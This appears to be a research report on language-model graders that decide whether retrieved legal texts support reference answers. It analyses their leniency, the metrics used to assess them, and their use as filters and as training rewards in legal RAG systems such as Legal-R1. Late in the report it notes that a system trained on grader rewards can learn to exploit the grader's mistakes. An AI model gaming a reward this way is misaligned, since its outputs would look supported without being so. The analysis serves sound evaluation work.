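# LLM graders of retrieved legal evidence: can they tell whether sources support a reference answer?

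## What the grader is asked to decide

A legal evidence grader is a large language model (LLM) that reads a legal text and decides whether the text supports a given answer. Its verdict is often just YES or NO. Developers of legal question-answering systems use graders so that a lawyer doesn't have to read every statute and case that a search returns. Many papers call such a model an "LLM judge", but this report uses "grader" to avoid confusion with court judges.

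The texts come from retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A RAG system holds a collection of documents, split into passages. When a user asks a question, a search component ranks the passages by how well they match it and sends the best few, called the retrieved evidence, to a language model, which writes an answer from them. The method suits law because legal answers should rest on authorities that people can inspect and cite, as *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test set built on Canadian case law, puts it. Butler and Butler (2026), in *Legal RAG Bench*, go further and argue that being able to check a legal conclusion often matters as much as whether it is correct.

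To test or train such a system, developers need questions with known answers, called reference answers, which a person has usually written or checked. Butler and Butler built each of their questions around one passage, the gold passage, and had experts write the answer. Reference answers can be wrong. Butler and Butler consider one in Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of AI models, almost certainly incorrect. The question concerns two brothers' plots of land and names no jurisdiction, and the official answer gives both plots to one brother. A support grader would not check for such an error, because it is asked to take the reference answer as given and decide whether the text justifies it.

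The grader receives the question, the reference answer, either one passage or the whole retrieved set, and an instruction that defines the possible verdicts. It outputs a label, such as YES or NO. A developer can use the grader as a filter, discarding whatever it marks NO, or use its verdicts as a reward to train a system to collect evidence that the grader will mark YES.

### Four questions and one jury

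It is easy to write an instruction that sounds like a question about support and is really about something else. Four questions need separating:

- Relevance: does the text bear on the question?
- Support: does the text, read alone, justify the reference answer?
- Sufficiency: does the retrieved evidence, taken as a whole, contain enough to reach the reference answer?
- Correctness: does a new answer, fresh from the system under test, agree with the reference answer?

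*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) contains an example that shows how much the four can differ. The question, from the criminal law of Victoria, Australia, is "Must jurors be excused after seeing pre-trial publicity?" The answer is "No. Judges can usually address prejudice through directions to the jury." Directions are a trial judge's instructions to jurors. A language model wrote this answer, which beat a bare "No." in a comparison in the paper, and it serves as the reference answer here. The word "usually" matters because a Victorian court may still excuse a potential juror who cannot consider the case impartially.

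Suppose a search returns four passages. All four are invented, and none is a statement of the law to rely on.

- The direction passage: "In Victoria, reading news reports about a case does not disqualify a juror. In most cases a direction to ignore the reports deals with any prejudice. The court may excuse a juror who still cannot be impartial."
- The contempt passage: "In Victoria, a newspaper that publishes material likely to prejudice a coming jury trial may commit contempt of court."
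- The no-exception passage: "In Victoria, jurors who have seen publicity about a case remain on the jury. The judge directs them to ignore it."
- The English passage: "In England and Wales, news coverage before a trial does not oblige the court to excuse jurors. The judge's directions usually deal with any prejudice."

The table gives the right verdicts. Each passage is judged for sufficiency as if it were the only one retrieved. For correctness, the table includes a new answer that a system might plausibly write from that passage.

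| Passage | Relevant? | Supports the reference answer? | Sufficient alone? | A new answer | Is the new answer correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | YES | YES | YES | "No. A direction to the jury is usually enough." | YES |
| Contempt | YES | NO | NO | "Yes. Publicity prejudices the trial, so those jurors must go." | NO |
| No-exception | YES | NO | NO | "No. Jurors always stay, whatever they have read." | NO |
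| English | YES | NO | NO | "No. Directions usually deal with the prejudice." | YES |

A grader that checks only for relevance returns YES for all four passages, because they are all about publicity and jury trials. Real texts can be more misleading than the invented contempt passage. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Contempt by publication (1)* discusses media publicity, jurors and judicial directions within a few lines, so its vocabulary closely matches the jury question. But it describes an assumption behind the law of contempt, that prejudice survives a trial despite judicial directions. If anything, that assumption points away from the reference answer.

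Texts like this, which resemble a supporting source but do not support the answer, are called hard negatives. To measure how they affect models that write answers, Franzone and colleagues removed the gold passage and its neighbours in the source book and put other passages in their place. The models correctly declined to answer 95.0% of the time when the replacements were random, and 74.0% of the time when a keyword search had picked them for the question. Franzone and colleagues also instruct their grader that "Topical overlap alone is not support."

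Careful people would disagree about the no-exception passage. It supports the "No" in the reference answer but not the "usually", because it leaves out the exception for a juror who cannot be impartial. The strict verdict is NO, since the reference answer states a qualified rule and the passage states an absolute one, but a grader told to look only at the bottom line would return YES and could defend it. When Franzone and colleagues grade new answers, they avoid this dispute by splitting the label into "correctness", which covers the bottom line, and "completeness", which covers the condition or exception needed to justify it.

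The same passage shows why the grader needs a separate question about sufficiency. Together with the provision on excusing jurors who cannot be impartial, the passage is enough to reach the reference answer, but neither text supports the whole answer alone.

With the English passage, the new answer is correct and faithful to the retrieved text, but a Victorian lawyer could not rely on that passage for the point, as the last column shows. Butler and Butler reason that when an answer is correct and grounded in the retrieved text, that text was probably relevant, even if it was not the passage they had marked. That inference is fair for their collection, which comes from a single Victorian manual, but much less safe for one that mixes legal systems.

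Published scores cover these questions only in part. Butler and Butler compute three scores. Correctness is 1 if the new answer entails the reference answer. Groundedness is 1 if the retrieved passages support the new answer, whether or not those passages are relevant. Retrieval accuracy is 1 if the search found the gold passage. None of these scores measures whether another passage supports the reference answer. With OpenAI's Text Embedding 3 Large as the search component, the system found the gold passage for 52% of questions and answered 76.5% correctly, averaged over two answering models. So at least 24.5% of the answers were correct without the gold passage. In some of those cases another passage presumably supported the answer, and in others the model may have relied on its training. A support grader is attractive because it could distinguish these cases and credit a supporting passage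 that nobody had marked.

Franzone and colleagues use separate calls to ask whether a new answer is supported and whether it is correct. The grader sees the retrieved text only in the first call and the reference answer only in the second. They set sufficiency by construction instead of asking a grader to judge it: evidence counts as sufficient if it includes the gold passage and insufficient if it excludes that passage and its neighbours. This works if the gold passage is complete and nothing elsewhere in the collection can replace it. In *Legal-R1*, Pang, Han and colleagues (2026) train a model that searches Chinese law over several rounds, and one term in its training score checks whether the evidence gathered supports the answer. Because that term assesses the gathered evidence as a whole, it is closer to sufficiency than to support in the strict sense.

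### Why support is harder to judge in law

On most subjects, a text's wording determines whether it supports a claim. A statute's legal status matters too, because the statute is the law itself rather than a document about it. Van Opijnen and Santos illustrate this distinction in *On the Concept of Relevance in Legal Information Retrieval* by comparing a database of legislation, which contains the legislation itself, with a database about classic cars, which contains documents about cars.

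Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Law* that a system should first check that a text comes from an admissible collection and has an identifiable version, then that it applies in law to the question at hand, and only then that its words support the proposition. They want errors at each stage reported separately. The English passage passes the check on wording but fails the one on legal application, and a reader who sees only NO cannot tell which check failed.

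Authority is the most basic of the legal conditions. Legislation and court decisions can be binding, unlike commentary. Within a court decision, the holding, meaning the ruling on which the result depends, carries more weight than remarks made in passing, which lawyers call dicta, even if the wording is identical. The gold passages behind the jury example come from a bench book, a manual for trial judges whose force derives from the statutes and cases it cites. A strict grader might reject them all as secondary material, which would be absurd for most purposes, so the instruction has to make clear what kind of source is good enough. This need not be a matter of taste, since *High Recall, Small Data* (2024) cites earlier work by van Opijnen and Santos in which legal professionals tended to agree strongly on authority and legal hierarchy as signs of relevance.

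Jurisdiction often goes unstated. The jury question names no state or country, so a grader that sees only the question, the reference answer and the English passage cannot tell that the passage is foreign to the dispute. A real text resembles this passage. *Pre-trial publicity*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, advises that a judge's warnings and directions can reinforce the effect of the evidence heard in court. It also deals with a slightly different issue, whether a court should halt a prosecution altogether. A reader in a hurry could miss both this difference and the foreign jurisdiction.

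Whether a source supports an answer can also depend on which version of the law is in force. Pang and colleagues asked for the text of Article 14 of China's Consumer Rights Protection Law. A model answering without search produced an older version, without the clause that protects consumers' personal information, while their search returned the current one. The wording doesn't show which version is current, so Pang and colleagues store an effective date with every article. Court rulings are harder to handle than amendments because a ruling can change what a provision means without changing its wording. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that a system would need information about when an interpretation changed the law and for whom, and that it should flag such a change for legal interpretation unless an authoritative source has recognised it. A grader cannot find effective dates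 or changes in interpretation in the passage itself.

Exceptions cause trouble when RAG systems split statutes into passages. A general rule may appear in one section and its exception several sections later, or a more specific statute may displace the rule entirely. Butler and Butler cap their passages at 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. Limits like this are common and can easily separate a rule from its exception.

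Some answers can only be supported by several texts together. One question in Pang and colleagues' paper is whether a debtor who misses a court's repayment deadline automatically goes on a blacklist. The answer is no, and reaching it takes three articles: one makes listing depend on the debtor's ability to pay, the next defines that ability, and another sets out exemptions. A strict grader that reads the articles one at a time should return NO for each, because none supports the answer alone. Those verdicts are correct, but filtering on them would remove all the evidence needed for the answer, so the grader has to see the articles together for questions of this kind.

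### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Researchers evaluate a grader by comparing its verdicts with those of competent people on the same items. Each item then falls into one of four cells. The counts below are invented and cover 100 passages.

| | Human verdict: YES | Human verdict: NO |
|---|---|---|
| Grader verdict: YES | 36 (true YES) | 15 (false YES) |
| Grader verdict: NO | 4 (false NO) | 45 (true NO) |

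A false YES is a YES where a competent human would answer NO, such as a YES for the contempt passage. A false NO is the reverse. This grader gives 15 false YESes and 4 false NOs. Leniency is a systematic excess of false YESes.

The base rate is the share of items that truly support the answer, here 40 of 100, or 40%. The true positive rate is the share of supporting items that the grader marks YES, here 36 of 40, or 90%. The true negative rate is the share of non-supporting items that it marks NO, here 45 of 60, or 75%. The last two rates are both needed to judge a grader, because one that always returns YES has a true positive rate of 100% and a true negative rate of zero.

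Franzone and colleagues found a case much like this when they gave a small model, Ministral-8B, yes-or-no questions on American housing law. It was right on 100% of the questions whose answer was "Yes" and 0.3% of those whose answer was "No". Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, was 50.2%, about what random guessing would score. The model was answering questions, not grading evidence, but balanced accuracy is calculated the same way for both.

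Plain agreement hides this sort of failure when the base rate is high. If 86% of items are supporting, a grader that returns nothing but YES agrees with the humans 86% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the table, the grader and the humans agree on 81 of 100 items. The grader marks 51% of items YES and the humans mark 40% YES, so by chance both would choose YES on 0.51 × 0.40 = 20.4% of items and NO on 0.49 × 0.60 = 29.4%, for a total chance agreement of 49.8%. Kappa is then (0.81 − 0.498) / (1 − 0.498), or about 0.62. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The grader that always returns YES has a kappa of 0.

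Kappa also has a weakness, because it changes with the base rate, the share of passages that are supporting. Suppose the same grader, which correctly labels 90% of supporting passages and 75% of the others, grades a set in which only 10% of passages are supporting. Agreement falls slightly to 76.5%, but kappa drops to about 0.33. Two studies that report different kappas may therefore have tested equally good graders on different sets of passages, so studies should report both rates and the base rate alongside kappa.

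Franzone and colleagues had four language models grade the same 1,139 answers and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. No human was among the raters, so kappa here measures consistency between models. The models agreed 84.3% of the time on whether the retrieved text supported the answer, but kappa was only 0.379. Franzone and colleagues point out that 86% of the labels were "fully supported", which raises chance agreement to 74.7%. This cannot fully explain the low kappa, because the same models reached a kappa of 0.771 on correctness, where chance agreement was also 74.7%. They agreed less on whether a legal text supports an answer than on whether the answer matches a reference.

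## How legal systems use support verdicts as filters and rewards

Language models often disagree about whether a legal text supports an answer, but developers already use their verdicts. Pang and colleagues use them at several stages of Legal-R1, a system for searching Chinese law. Before training, a language model selects the legal texts used to make questions. During training, a grader scores the system's attempts, and those scores shape what the system learns to look for. After training, a language model screens the provisions that each search returns.

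### The reward in Legal-R1

Legal-R1 has three parts. The "Lawyer" decides what to search for and when to stop, the "Legal Assistant" runs the searches, and the "Judge", which is not a grader, writes the final answer. Pang and colleagues train only the Lawyer, which starts out as Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba.

Training has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the Lawyer learns to imitate example searches by a "teacher" model. Reinforcement learning follows, using a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The Lawyer makes eight attempts at each question, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes the above-average attempts more likely. The reward is a sum:

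reward = 1.00 × answer accuracy + 0.08 × trajectory alignment + 0.32 × evidence gain + 0.20 × query quality + format − penalty − 0.08 × KL

- Answer accuracy compares the final answer with the reference answer.
- Trajectory alignment compares the attempt's sequence of searches with the teacher's.
- Evidence gain checks whether the retrieved evidence supports the reference answer.
- Query quality rates the search queries.
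- Format checks that the attempt uses the required tags correctly.
- The penalty applies to long-winded attempts and repeated search loops.
- KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the model from a reference version. Subtracting it discourages large changes.

A small bonus also goes to attempts that use about as many searches as the teacher did.

Evidence gain is the support verdict. It depends on the reference answer, not the system's answer, so an attempt can receive it with a wrong answer or miss it with a correct one, for instance when the model answers without retrieving the relevant law. Pang and colleagues do not specify the range of the four weighted terms, but if each runs from 0 to 1, evidence gain accounts for 0.32 of a possible 1.60, or a fifth.

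That fraction can understate its influence. In its usual form, GRPO converts each reward into an "advantage", which sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages the attempt:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a system trained this way makes eight attempts at the jury question. All eight answer correctly, and their scores differ only on evidence. Four found the direction passage and score 1.32, while the other four found only the contempt passage and score 1.00. The mean is 1.16 and the standard deviation is 0.16, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The advantages would be the same if the support verdict had a weight of 0.03 instead of 0.32. Whenever attempts tie on everything else, the support verdict alone determines which searches training reinforces, however small its weight.

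The quality of that verdict is hard to judge from what Pang and colleagues report. They use a separate copy of Qwen3-8B to compute rewards but don't say which terms it computes. Evidence gain is presumably one of them, since no simple rule could check it. They also mention a "fine-tuned critique model" when discussing earlier work, but describe no such fine-tuning. The Lawyer, the Legal Assistant, the Judge and the reward grader all come from the same base model, so they may share misunderstandings of the law. Other researchers have also found that Qwen3-8B tends to overrate.

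The reference answers also call for caution because they appear to be written largely by models. DeepSeek-V3 generated question-and-answer pairs from legal materials, and the teacher model produced the answers at the end of the example searches. Automatic checks removed questions that gave away their answers or overlapped with the test sets, but Pang and colleagues mention no review by lawyers. If a reference answer is wrong, even a perfectly accurate support grader will reward the system for finding evidence that seems to back the error.

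Pang and colleagues' appendix contains the prompts for screening provisions, summarising cases and writing answers, but not the prompt for the reward grader, so readers cannot tell whether the grader answers only YES or NO, or whether its instructions warn against mistaking a shared topic for support. They report no training run without the evidence term for comparison, and no human check of the reward grader.

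The results do little to fill these gaps. Pang and colleagues average the standard metric and a score from another language model across two Chinese legal benchmarks. With retrieval but no training, Qwen3-8B averages 54.67. Supervised fine-tuning adds 5.31 points, raising the average to 59.98, and reinforcement learning with all the reward terms combined adds another 0.30, raising it to 60.28. They take this last gain as confirmation that reinforcement learning refines the search strategy, but they report no repeated training runs, and a difference this small could be chance.

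In a direct test of retrieval on 769 questions that call for a particular provision, Legal-R1 found the right one 80.9% of the time, compared with 77.9% for BM25, a standard keyword search. Because this compares the whole system with a keyword search, it doesn't show that the reward improved the evidence. That would require a comparison with the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning.

### Other rewards in legal training

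Four other studies train legal models with rewards that resemble evidence gain in some respects. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict prison terms in Chinese criminal cases. *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* (Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues, 2025) trains models to answer questions on Thai law and cite the relevant sections. *LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) scores Chinese legal answers for style, content and reasoning. *Enhancing Judgment Document Generation via Agentic Legal Information Collection and Rubric-Guided Optimization* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Judge-R1, a system that drafts Chinese criminal judgments.

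| Study | What the reward assesses | Grader | Compared with | Human check of the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | Retrieved evidence | Qwen3-8B | Reference answer | None reported |
| Chen and colleagues | List of sentencing factors | Qwen3-32B | Facts of the case | Three legal experts, 200 cases |
| Akarajaradwong and colleagues | New answer | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Reference answer | 200 and 150 labelled items, source of labels not stated |
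| Cai and colleagues | New answer | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, plus formulas | Question and scoring guide | None reported |
| Su and colleagues | Drafted judgment | Formulas, no LLM grader | Real judgment | None reported |

Only Legal-R1's evidence gain asks whether retrieved law supports a reference answer. The sentencing reward is the nearest relative, because it also asks whether a source supports a claim. Here the source is the facts of the case, and the claim is a list of sentencing factors, such as the sum stolen, a confession or the victim's forgiveness. The model lists these factors before it predicts a prison term. Qwen3-32B then reads the facts and the list and gives a whole number from 1 to 10, which Chen and colleagues rescale to run from 0 to 1. It does not see the statutes or sentencing guidelines that the model retrieved. The full reward is:

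reward = 0.8 × outcome + 0.2 × factor score

The outcome is 1 if the predicted term falls in the correct one of ten ranges, and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues print the grader's prompt, which is fairly strict. The grader should deduct three to five points for a key factor that the facts contradict, and one to three for speculation with no basis in the facts. It may make reasonable inferences, but should give a lower score when information is missing.

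Chen and colleagues also ran the ablation that Legal-R1 lacks, training the model with and without the factor score. They tested both versions on 1,698 cases at several points in training. The version with the factor score was more accurate at every point after the start, by 1.1 to 3.9 percentage points. At the last reported point, its accuracy was 38.4%, versus 36.2% without it. This is reasonable evidence that an LLM's verdicts on support can improve a legal system, at least when the source is a set of facts.

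Their human check is the most thorough of the five. Three legal experts rated the factor lists for 200 cases on the same 1–10 scale. Qwen3-32B's scores had a correlation of 0.587 with the experts' combined scores (1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none), while the experts' correlation with one another was 0.637. With 200 cases, the 95% confidence interval around 0.587 runs from roughly 0.49 to 0.67, so the grader may agree with the experts about as well as the experts agree with one another. The correlation varied widely by grader, falling to 0.451 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.324 for GPT-4o.

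However, correlation cannot reveal leniency. Adding two points to every grader score would leave its correlation with the experts' scores unchanged, and Chen and colleagues do not report average scores. A uniform excess would do little harm in GRPO, because subtracting the group mean cancels it, but an excess that went mainly to unsupported lists would do real harm. It is also unclear whether the 200 lists came from the model before or after reinforcement learning. This matters because training pushes a model towards outputs that its grader scores highly, so the lists it writes afterwards may contain mistakes that the grader is bad at detecting.

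The Thai reward scores the evidence and the answer separately. Simple rules score the evidence, giving an attempt points for citing only sections that were in its prompt and for matching the sections marked as correct in the dataset. Akarajaradwong and colleagues tried two methods of scoring the answer. In one, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged how fully the new answer covered the reference answer and whether it contradicted the reference. In the other, an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, measured how similar the two answers were.

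On questions about Thai corporate and commercial law, training with similarity scores gave all three models a higher overall score than training with the LLM grader, although the LLM grader led to fewer contradictions. Each training run took 104 hours of GPU time with similarity scores and 264 with the LLM grader. On harder questions from real tax rulings, the LLM grader gave the higher overall score for two of the three models. Similarity scores on these questions had almost no relationship with whether an answer was complete or consistent. A tax answer draws on 2.62 sections of law on average, and two answers can share most of their wording but apply those sections differently.

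Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested their LLM grader against coverage labels for 200 items and consistency labels for 150. Its F1, which combines the share of its positive verdicts that are right with the share of true positives it finds, was 0.84 on coverage and 0.97 on consistency. GPT-4o scored 0.88 and 0.98. The researchers do not say who made the labels. All the items came from the easier corporate and commercial questions, so the test left out the tax rulings, where the LLM grader seemed to have an advantage over similarity.

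Cai and colleagues use no reference answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reads only the question and the new answer, then scores how the answer treats the people involved, the facts, the statutes and the legal outcome. This is a clear advantage for open-ended questions, which may have no agreed reference answer. But the grader doesn't receive the text of any statute either. It is told to give a very low score to phrases like "according to relevant law", a high score to the name of a law with an article number, and the highest score to an answer that also gives the content of the rule. The grader can judge only from memory whether the cited article supports the conclusion, so a detailed citation to the wrong article might score well.

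Cai and colleagues use these scores to train reward models, which then supply the rewards for GRPO. On a set of five Chinese legal tasks, this raised the average from 60.62 after supervised fine-tuning to 66.66, while a simpler reward based only on the final answer reached 60.86. The simpler reward did better on predicting the correct statutory articles, the task closest to finding the right law, with 80.45 against 78.64. Legal experts helped design the scoring categories, but Cai and colleagues do not report that any expert checked the scores. They tested the scores indirectly by choosing the highest-scoring of five models' answers, which gave an average of 60.27, compared with 49.63 for the five models overall. The scores clearly carry information about quality, but this test does not show that they detect unsupported citations.

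Su and colleagues compute the reward for drafted judgments without an LLM grader. Legal correctness has a weight of 0.6 and depends on how well the draft's statutes, charges, prison term and fine match those in the real judgment. For prison terms and fines, the score falls in proportion to the error. If the real sentence is 36 months and the draft gives 24, the score is 1 − 12/36, or about 0.67. Similarity to the wording of the real judgment has a weight of 0.3. "Reasoning quality" has the remaining weight of 0.1 and measures only the length of the model's reasoning and how repetitive its structure is.

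Judge-R1's reward formulas avoid the risk of a lenient grader, but they have other limits. They penalize a draft for citing a suitable statute that the real judgment did not cite, but not for citing the right statute for a bad reason. With Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Judge-R1 raised the F1 score for cited statutes to 0.738, from 0.640 after supervised fine-tuning. But Judge-R1 also received retrieved statutes and cases, which the fine-tuned model did not, so this comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the reward.

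### Training a grader by removing the evidence

Developers can also train the grader itself. Franzone and colleagues do this with preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same question, one marked as better. Removing the gold passage tells them in advance when a model should decline to answer. They build the pairs as follows:

1. For each of Butler and Butler's 100 questions, they assemble six sets of ten passages. Three sets contain the gold passage and nine others. Three contain neither the gold passage nor anything from the same topic in the source book. They choose the other passages at random, by keyword search or by a search for similar meaning.
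2. Four open-weight models answer each question from each set, which gives 2,400 answers.
3. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, labels each answer. It records whether the model attempted an answer or abstained. If there was an attempt, it also records whether the passages support it, whether it is correct and whether it is complete.
4. They compare every two answers that came from the same question and passages. If the gold passage is missing, abstaining beats attempting. If it is present, attempting beats abstaining, and two attempts are compared on support, then correctness, then completeness. They discard ties.

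Of 3,600 comparisons, 1,220 produced a pair. Franzone and colleagues call the collection LegalRewardBench, a name also used by a different benchmark from October 2026. Whether the response attempted an answer at all decided 957 of the pairs, or 78%. Only 169 were decided by whether the passages supported an attempted answer, 56 by correctness, and 38 by completeness. A grader trained on the collection therefore learns mostly when to answer, and much less about how to tell a supported answer from an unsupported one.

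Franzone and colleagues then fine-tuned small models on the pairs and measured how often they gave the better answer a higher score. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Ministral-8B started at 59.3% and reached only 61.9% after training on the legal pairs. Training on pairs from outside law raised it to 67.6%.

The length of the answers explains much of the disappointing result. When the gold passage was missing, the better answers averaged 12 tokens (words or parts of words) because most were brief refusals, while the worse answers averaged 104. When the gold passage was present and one answer was a refusal, the better answers were longer on average. A model could learn about length from these pairs without learning to read the evidence. Franzone and colleagues had the refusals and the worse answers rewritten to match the better ones more closely in length. Training on the rewritten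 legal pairs raised accuracy to 81.8%, and adding the pairs from outside law raised it to 84.9%. The test pairs were rewritten in a similar way, so part of the improvement may come from learning to recognise the rewriting.

Questions on American law provide an independent test. Before training, Ministral-8B answered "Yes" to almost all of the yes-or-no housing questions. Training raised its accuracy on them from 54.2% to 70.4% and removed its strong bias towards "Yes". It now got 60.7% right when the correct answer was "Yes" and 74.2% when it was "No". The gain on bar exam questions was smaller, from 56.4% to 60.7%, and with only 117 questions it could easily be chance. Two larger Qwen models improved by less than three percentage points on either test. Franzone and colleagues have not yet tested whether using these graders as a reward leads a system to write better legal answers.

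To check the labels, Franzone and colleagues rebuilt the pairs using labels from three other language models. The better answer stayed the same in 1,119 of the 1,220 pairs, or 91.7%. This measures agreement among models, and they acknowledge that it does not replace a check by legal experts.

The 91.7% also depends heavily on the easy cases. The models almost never disagreed about whether an answer was a refusal, and 99.8% of the pairs decided on that basis (about 955 of 957) stayed the same. Only about 164 of the other 263 pairs (62%) stayed the same. Those pairs depend on a judgment about support, correctness or completeness, and the choice of grader matters a great deal for them.

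### Filters before and after the search

Developers can use reference answers only while building a dataset or training a model, because a new user's question has no reference answer yet. A filter in a working system therefore usually checks whether a passage meets the request that the system sent to its search component.

Legal-R1 uses Qwen3-8B to filter search results in a working system. The model receives the Lawyer's query, a short description of what the Lawyer is looking for and the provisions that the search returned. It must reply with only the numbers of the provisions to keep, or an empty list if none fits. It must not pad the list with irrelevant provisions, and if the Lawyer wants a particular article, it must discard every other one. This works well if the Lawyer asked for the right article. But if the Lawyer asked for the general rule and the answer lies in an exception in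 another article, a filter that follows these instructions will discard the exception.

Pang and colleagues found that adding the filter lowered the average score from 55.91 to 54.67 with the untrained Qwen3-8B as the Lawyer, but raised it from 59.55 to 60.28 with the trained Lawyer. The trained Lawyer may make more precise requests, which are easier to screen against, or the untrained one may benefit from the extra provisions that the filter removes. Counting how often the filter discarded a provision that the answer needed would help decide between these explanations, but Pang and colleagues don't report that count.

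Pang and colleagues use another filter earlier, when they create the training questions. For each legal text and type of question, a language model decides whether the text contains enough facts and legal conditions to produce a verifiable answer. A statute might be enough for a question about its content, but not for one about the right sentence in a particular case. The model gives a yes-or-no verdict on sufficiency with a brief justification, and the system skips any combination of text and question type that the model rejects. The final dataset has 18,940 questions, but they do not report how many combinations the filter rejected or whether a person reviewed any of its decisions.

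Wrongly rejecting a text at this stage loses one possible question, which matters little when there are plenty of other texts. Wrongly accepting one is worse because it can put a question into the dataset with an answer that its source doesn't support. That answer may then become the reference answer, in which case the reward grader judges evidence against another model's mistake.

Su and colleagues train their filter on labelled evidence. After several searches, a language model chooses a small set of statutes and earlier cases from the candidates. Its reward depends on how many of its top five choices are in the labelled evidence for the case, and on how much of the labelled evidence among the candidates it keeps. A penalty discourages it from keeping too many statutes, and Su and colleagues adjusted this penalty to avoid cutting too much. If the filter still keeps fewer than a minimum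 number of statutes, the system adds back the highest-ranked ones the filter left out. This limits the damage when the filter wrongly rejects statutes, but it also lets some weaker ones back in.

The full search system put 78.1% of the labelled evidence in its top five results, compared with 55.3% for the best earlier system, and 91.6% in its top ten, compared with 82.6%. These gains come from better queries and ranking as well as the filter, and Su and colleagues do not separate their effects. The labels make the filter easy to test, but testing against them counts every unlabelled statute as wrong, including any that would support the judgment equally well.

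### Better evidence and better answers

Rewarding or filtering for good evidence can improve a system's citations without improving its answers. Akarajaradwong and colleagues trained one Thai model, OpenThaiGPT1.5, with rewards for format and citations only. Its F1 score for citing the right sections rose from 0.43 to 0.67, but its answers covered slightly less of the reference answer (0.548, down from 0.556) and were less consistent with it (0.804, down from 0.823). Adding a reward for the answer itself reversed both declines and raised the citation score further, to 0.72 when that reward came from an LLM grader and 0.70 when it came from a similarity measure.

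Su and colleagues saw a similar split when they compared two existing ways of training a model to draft judgments. One version of Qwen3-4B-Thinking learned from real judgments alone, and the other also received retrieved statutes and cases. With retrieval, the drafts cited 70.6% of the correct statutes, up from 57.5%, but the score for how close their prison terms were to the real sentences fell from 0.622 to 0.573. Because a model can cite more of the right law and still apply it less well, a change in answer scores is weak evidence of whether a support grader works. Testing the grader requires comparing its verdicts directly with those of people who know the law.

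## What false YES verdicts do to a filter and to a reward

A developer can estimate a grader's true positive and true negative rates by having people who know the law check a sample of its verdicts. These rates and the base rate determine what a filter keeps. They predict less reliably how well a system will learn when the verdicts are used as a reward, because the system can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

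### What a filter keeps

A YES is either correct, because the item supports the answer, or false, because it doesn't. Adding the two kinds gives the share of items that the grader marks YES:

share marked YES = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × (1 − true negative rate)

A filter keeps exactly these items. The share of kept items that truly support the answer, called precision, is the first part of that sum divided by the whole:

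precision = (base rate × true positive rate) / share marked YES

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) applies the first formula to language models that grade feedback on students' code. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to work out when a raw share of YES verdicts is misleading.

Suppose a search system returns one set of passages for each of 100 questions, and 40 of the sets support their reference answers. A lenient grader has a true positive rate of 0.96 and a true negative rate of 0.25, while a strict grader has rates of 0.85 and 0.97. These rates come from other tasks and are only illustrative. The lenient grader's rates are from the work on code feedback, and the strict grader's are from a comparison of an LLM's grades of legal answers with lawyers' grades.

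| | No filter | Lenient grader | Strict grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets kept | 100 | 83.4 | 35.8 |
| Supporting sets kept | 40 | 38.4 | 34.0 |
| Non-supporting sets kept | 60 | 45.0 | 1.8 |
| Precision | 40% | 46% | 95% |

The lenient filter is barely better than no filter. The strict one removes nearly all the bad sets but also removes six good ones, which matters if the system cannot search again.

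Making the lenient grader better at recognising good evidence would not help much. Even with a perfect true positive rate, its precision would rise only to 47%, because it would still accept 45 of the 60 bad sets. It discards too few sets, but its NO verdicts are about as trustworthy as the strict grader's. About 90% of the sets it discards are truly non-supporting, compared with 91% for the strict grader.

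Precision also depends heavily on the base rate. If only 10% of items are supporting, precision drops to 12% for the lenient grader and 76% for the strict one. A base rate this low is realistic when the grader reads passages one at a time. In the sets Franzone and colleagues built, for example, at most one passage in ten was the gold passage. The passages a grader wrongly accepts are also likely to be harmful, since text that resembles support is more likely to mislead both the grader and the model that writes the answer.

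Some developers may also want to measure search quality by the share of YES verdicts. With the lenient grader, that share would be 83% when only 40% of the sets truly support the answer. If a better search engine doubled the true share to 80%, the measured share would rise only to 92%. By Lee and colleagues' analysis, a grader with these lenient rates overstates support whenever the true share is below about 95%. The strict grader overstates it below about 17% and understates it above that, so its measured share here is 36% instead of 40%.

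### How accuracy hides leniency

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, can make a lenient grader look excellent when few items are bad. In Jain and colleagues' data, only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. With the same share of bad items, the lenient grader's accuracy would be 0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.25, or about 91%. The table compares the lenient grader with the strict grader and with one that always returns YES.

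| Grader | Accuracy when 40% of items are good | Accuracy when 92.5% are good |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 53% | 91% |
| Strict | 92% | 86% |
| Always YES | 40% | 92.5% |

On the mostly good items, a developer who chose by accuracy would prefer the lenient grader to the strict one, but accepting every item without a grader would be more accurate than either. Legal test sets can easily be this lopsided. In Franzone and colleagues' data, for example, 86% of the labels were "fully supported".

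### What errors do to the size of a reward

A filter's mistake affects one item. A reward's mistake can change the system itself, since training repeats whatever earned the reward.

Suppose a YES is worth 1 and a NO is worth 0. Supporting evidence then earns the true positive rate on average, and non-supporting evidence earns 1 minus the true negative rate. The expected gap between them is:

gap = true positive rate + true negative rate − 1

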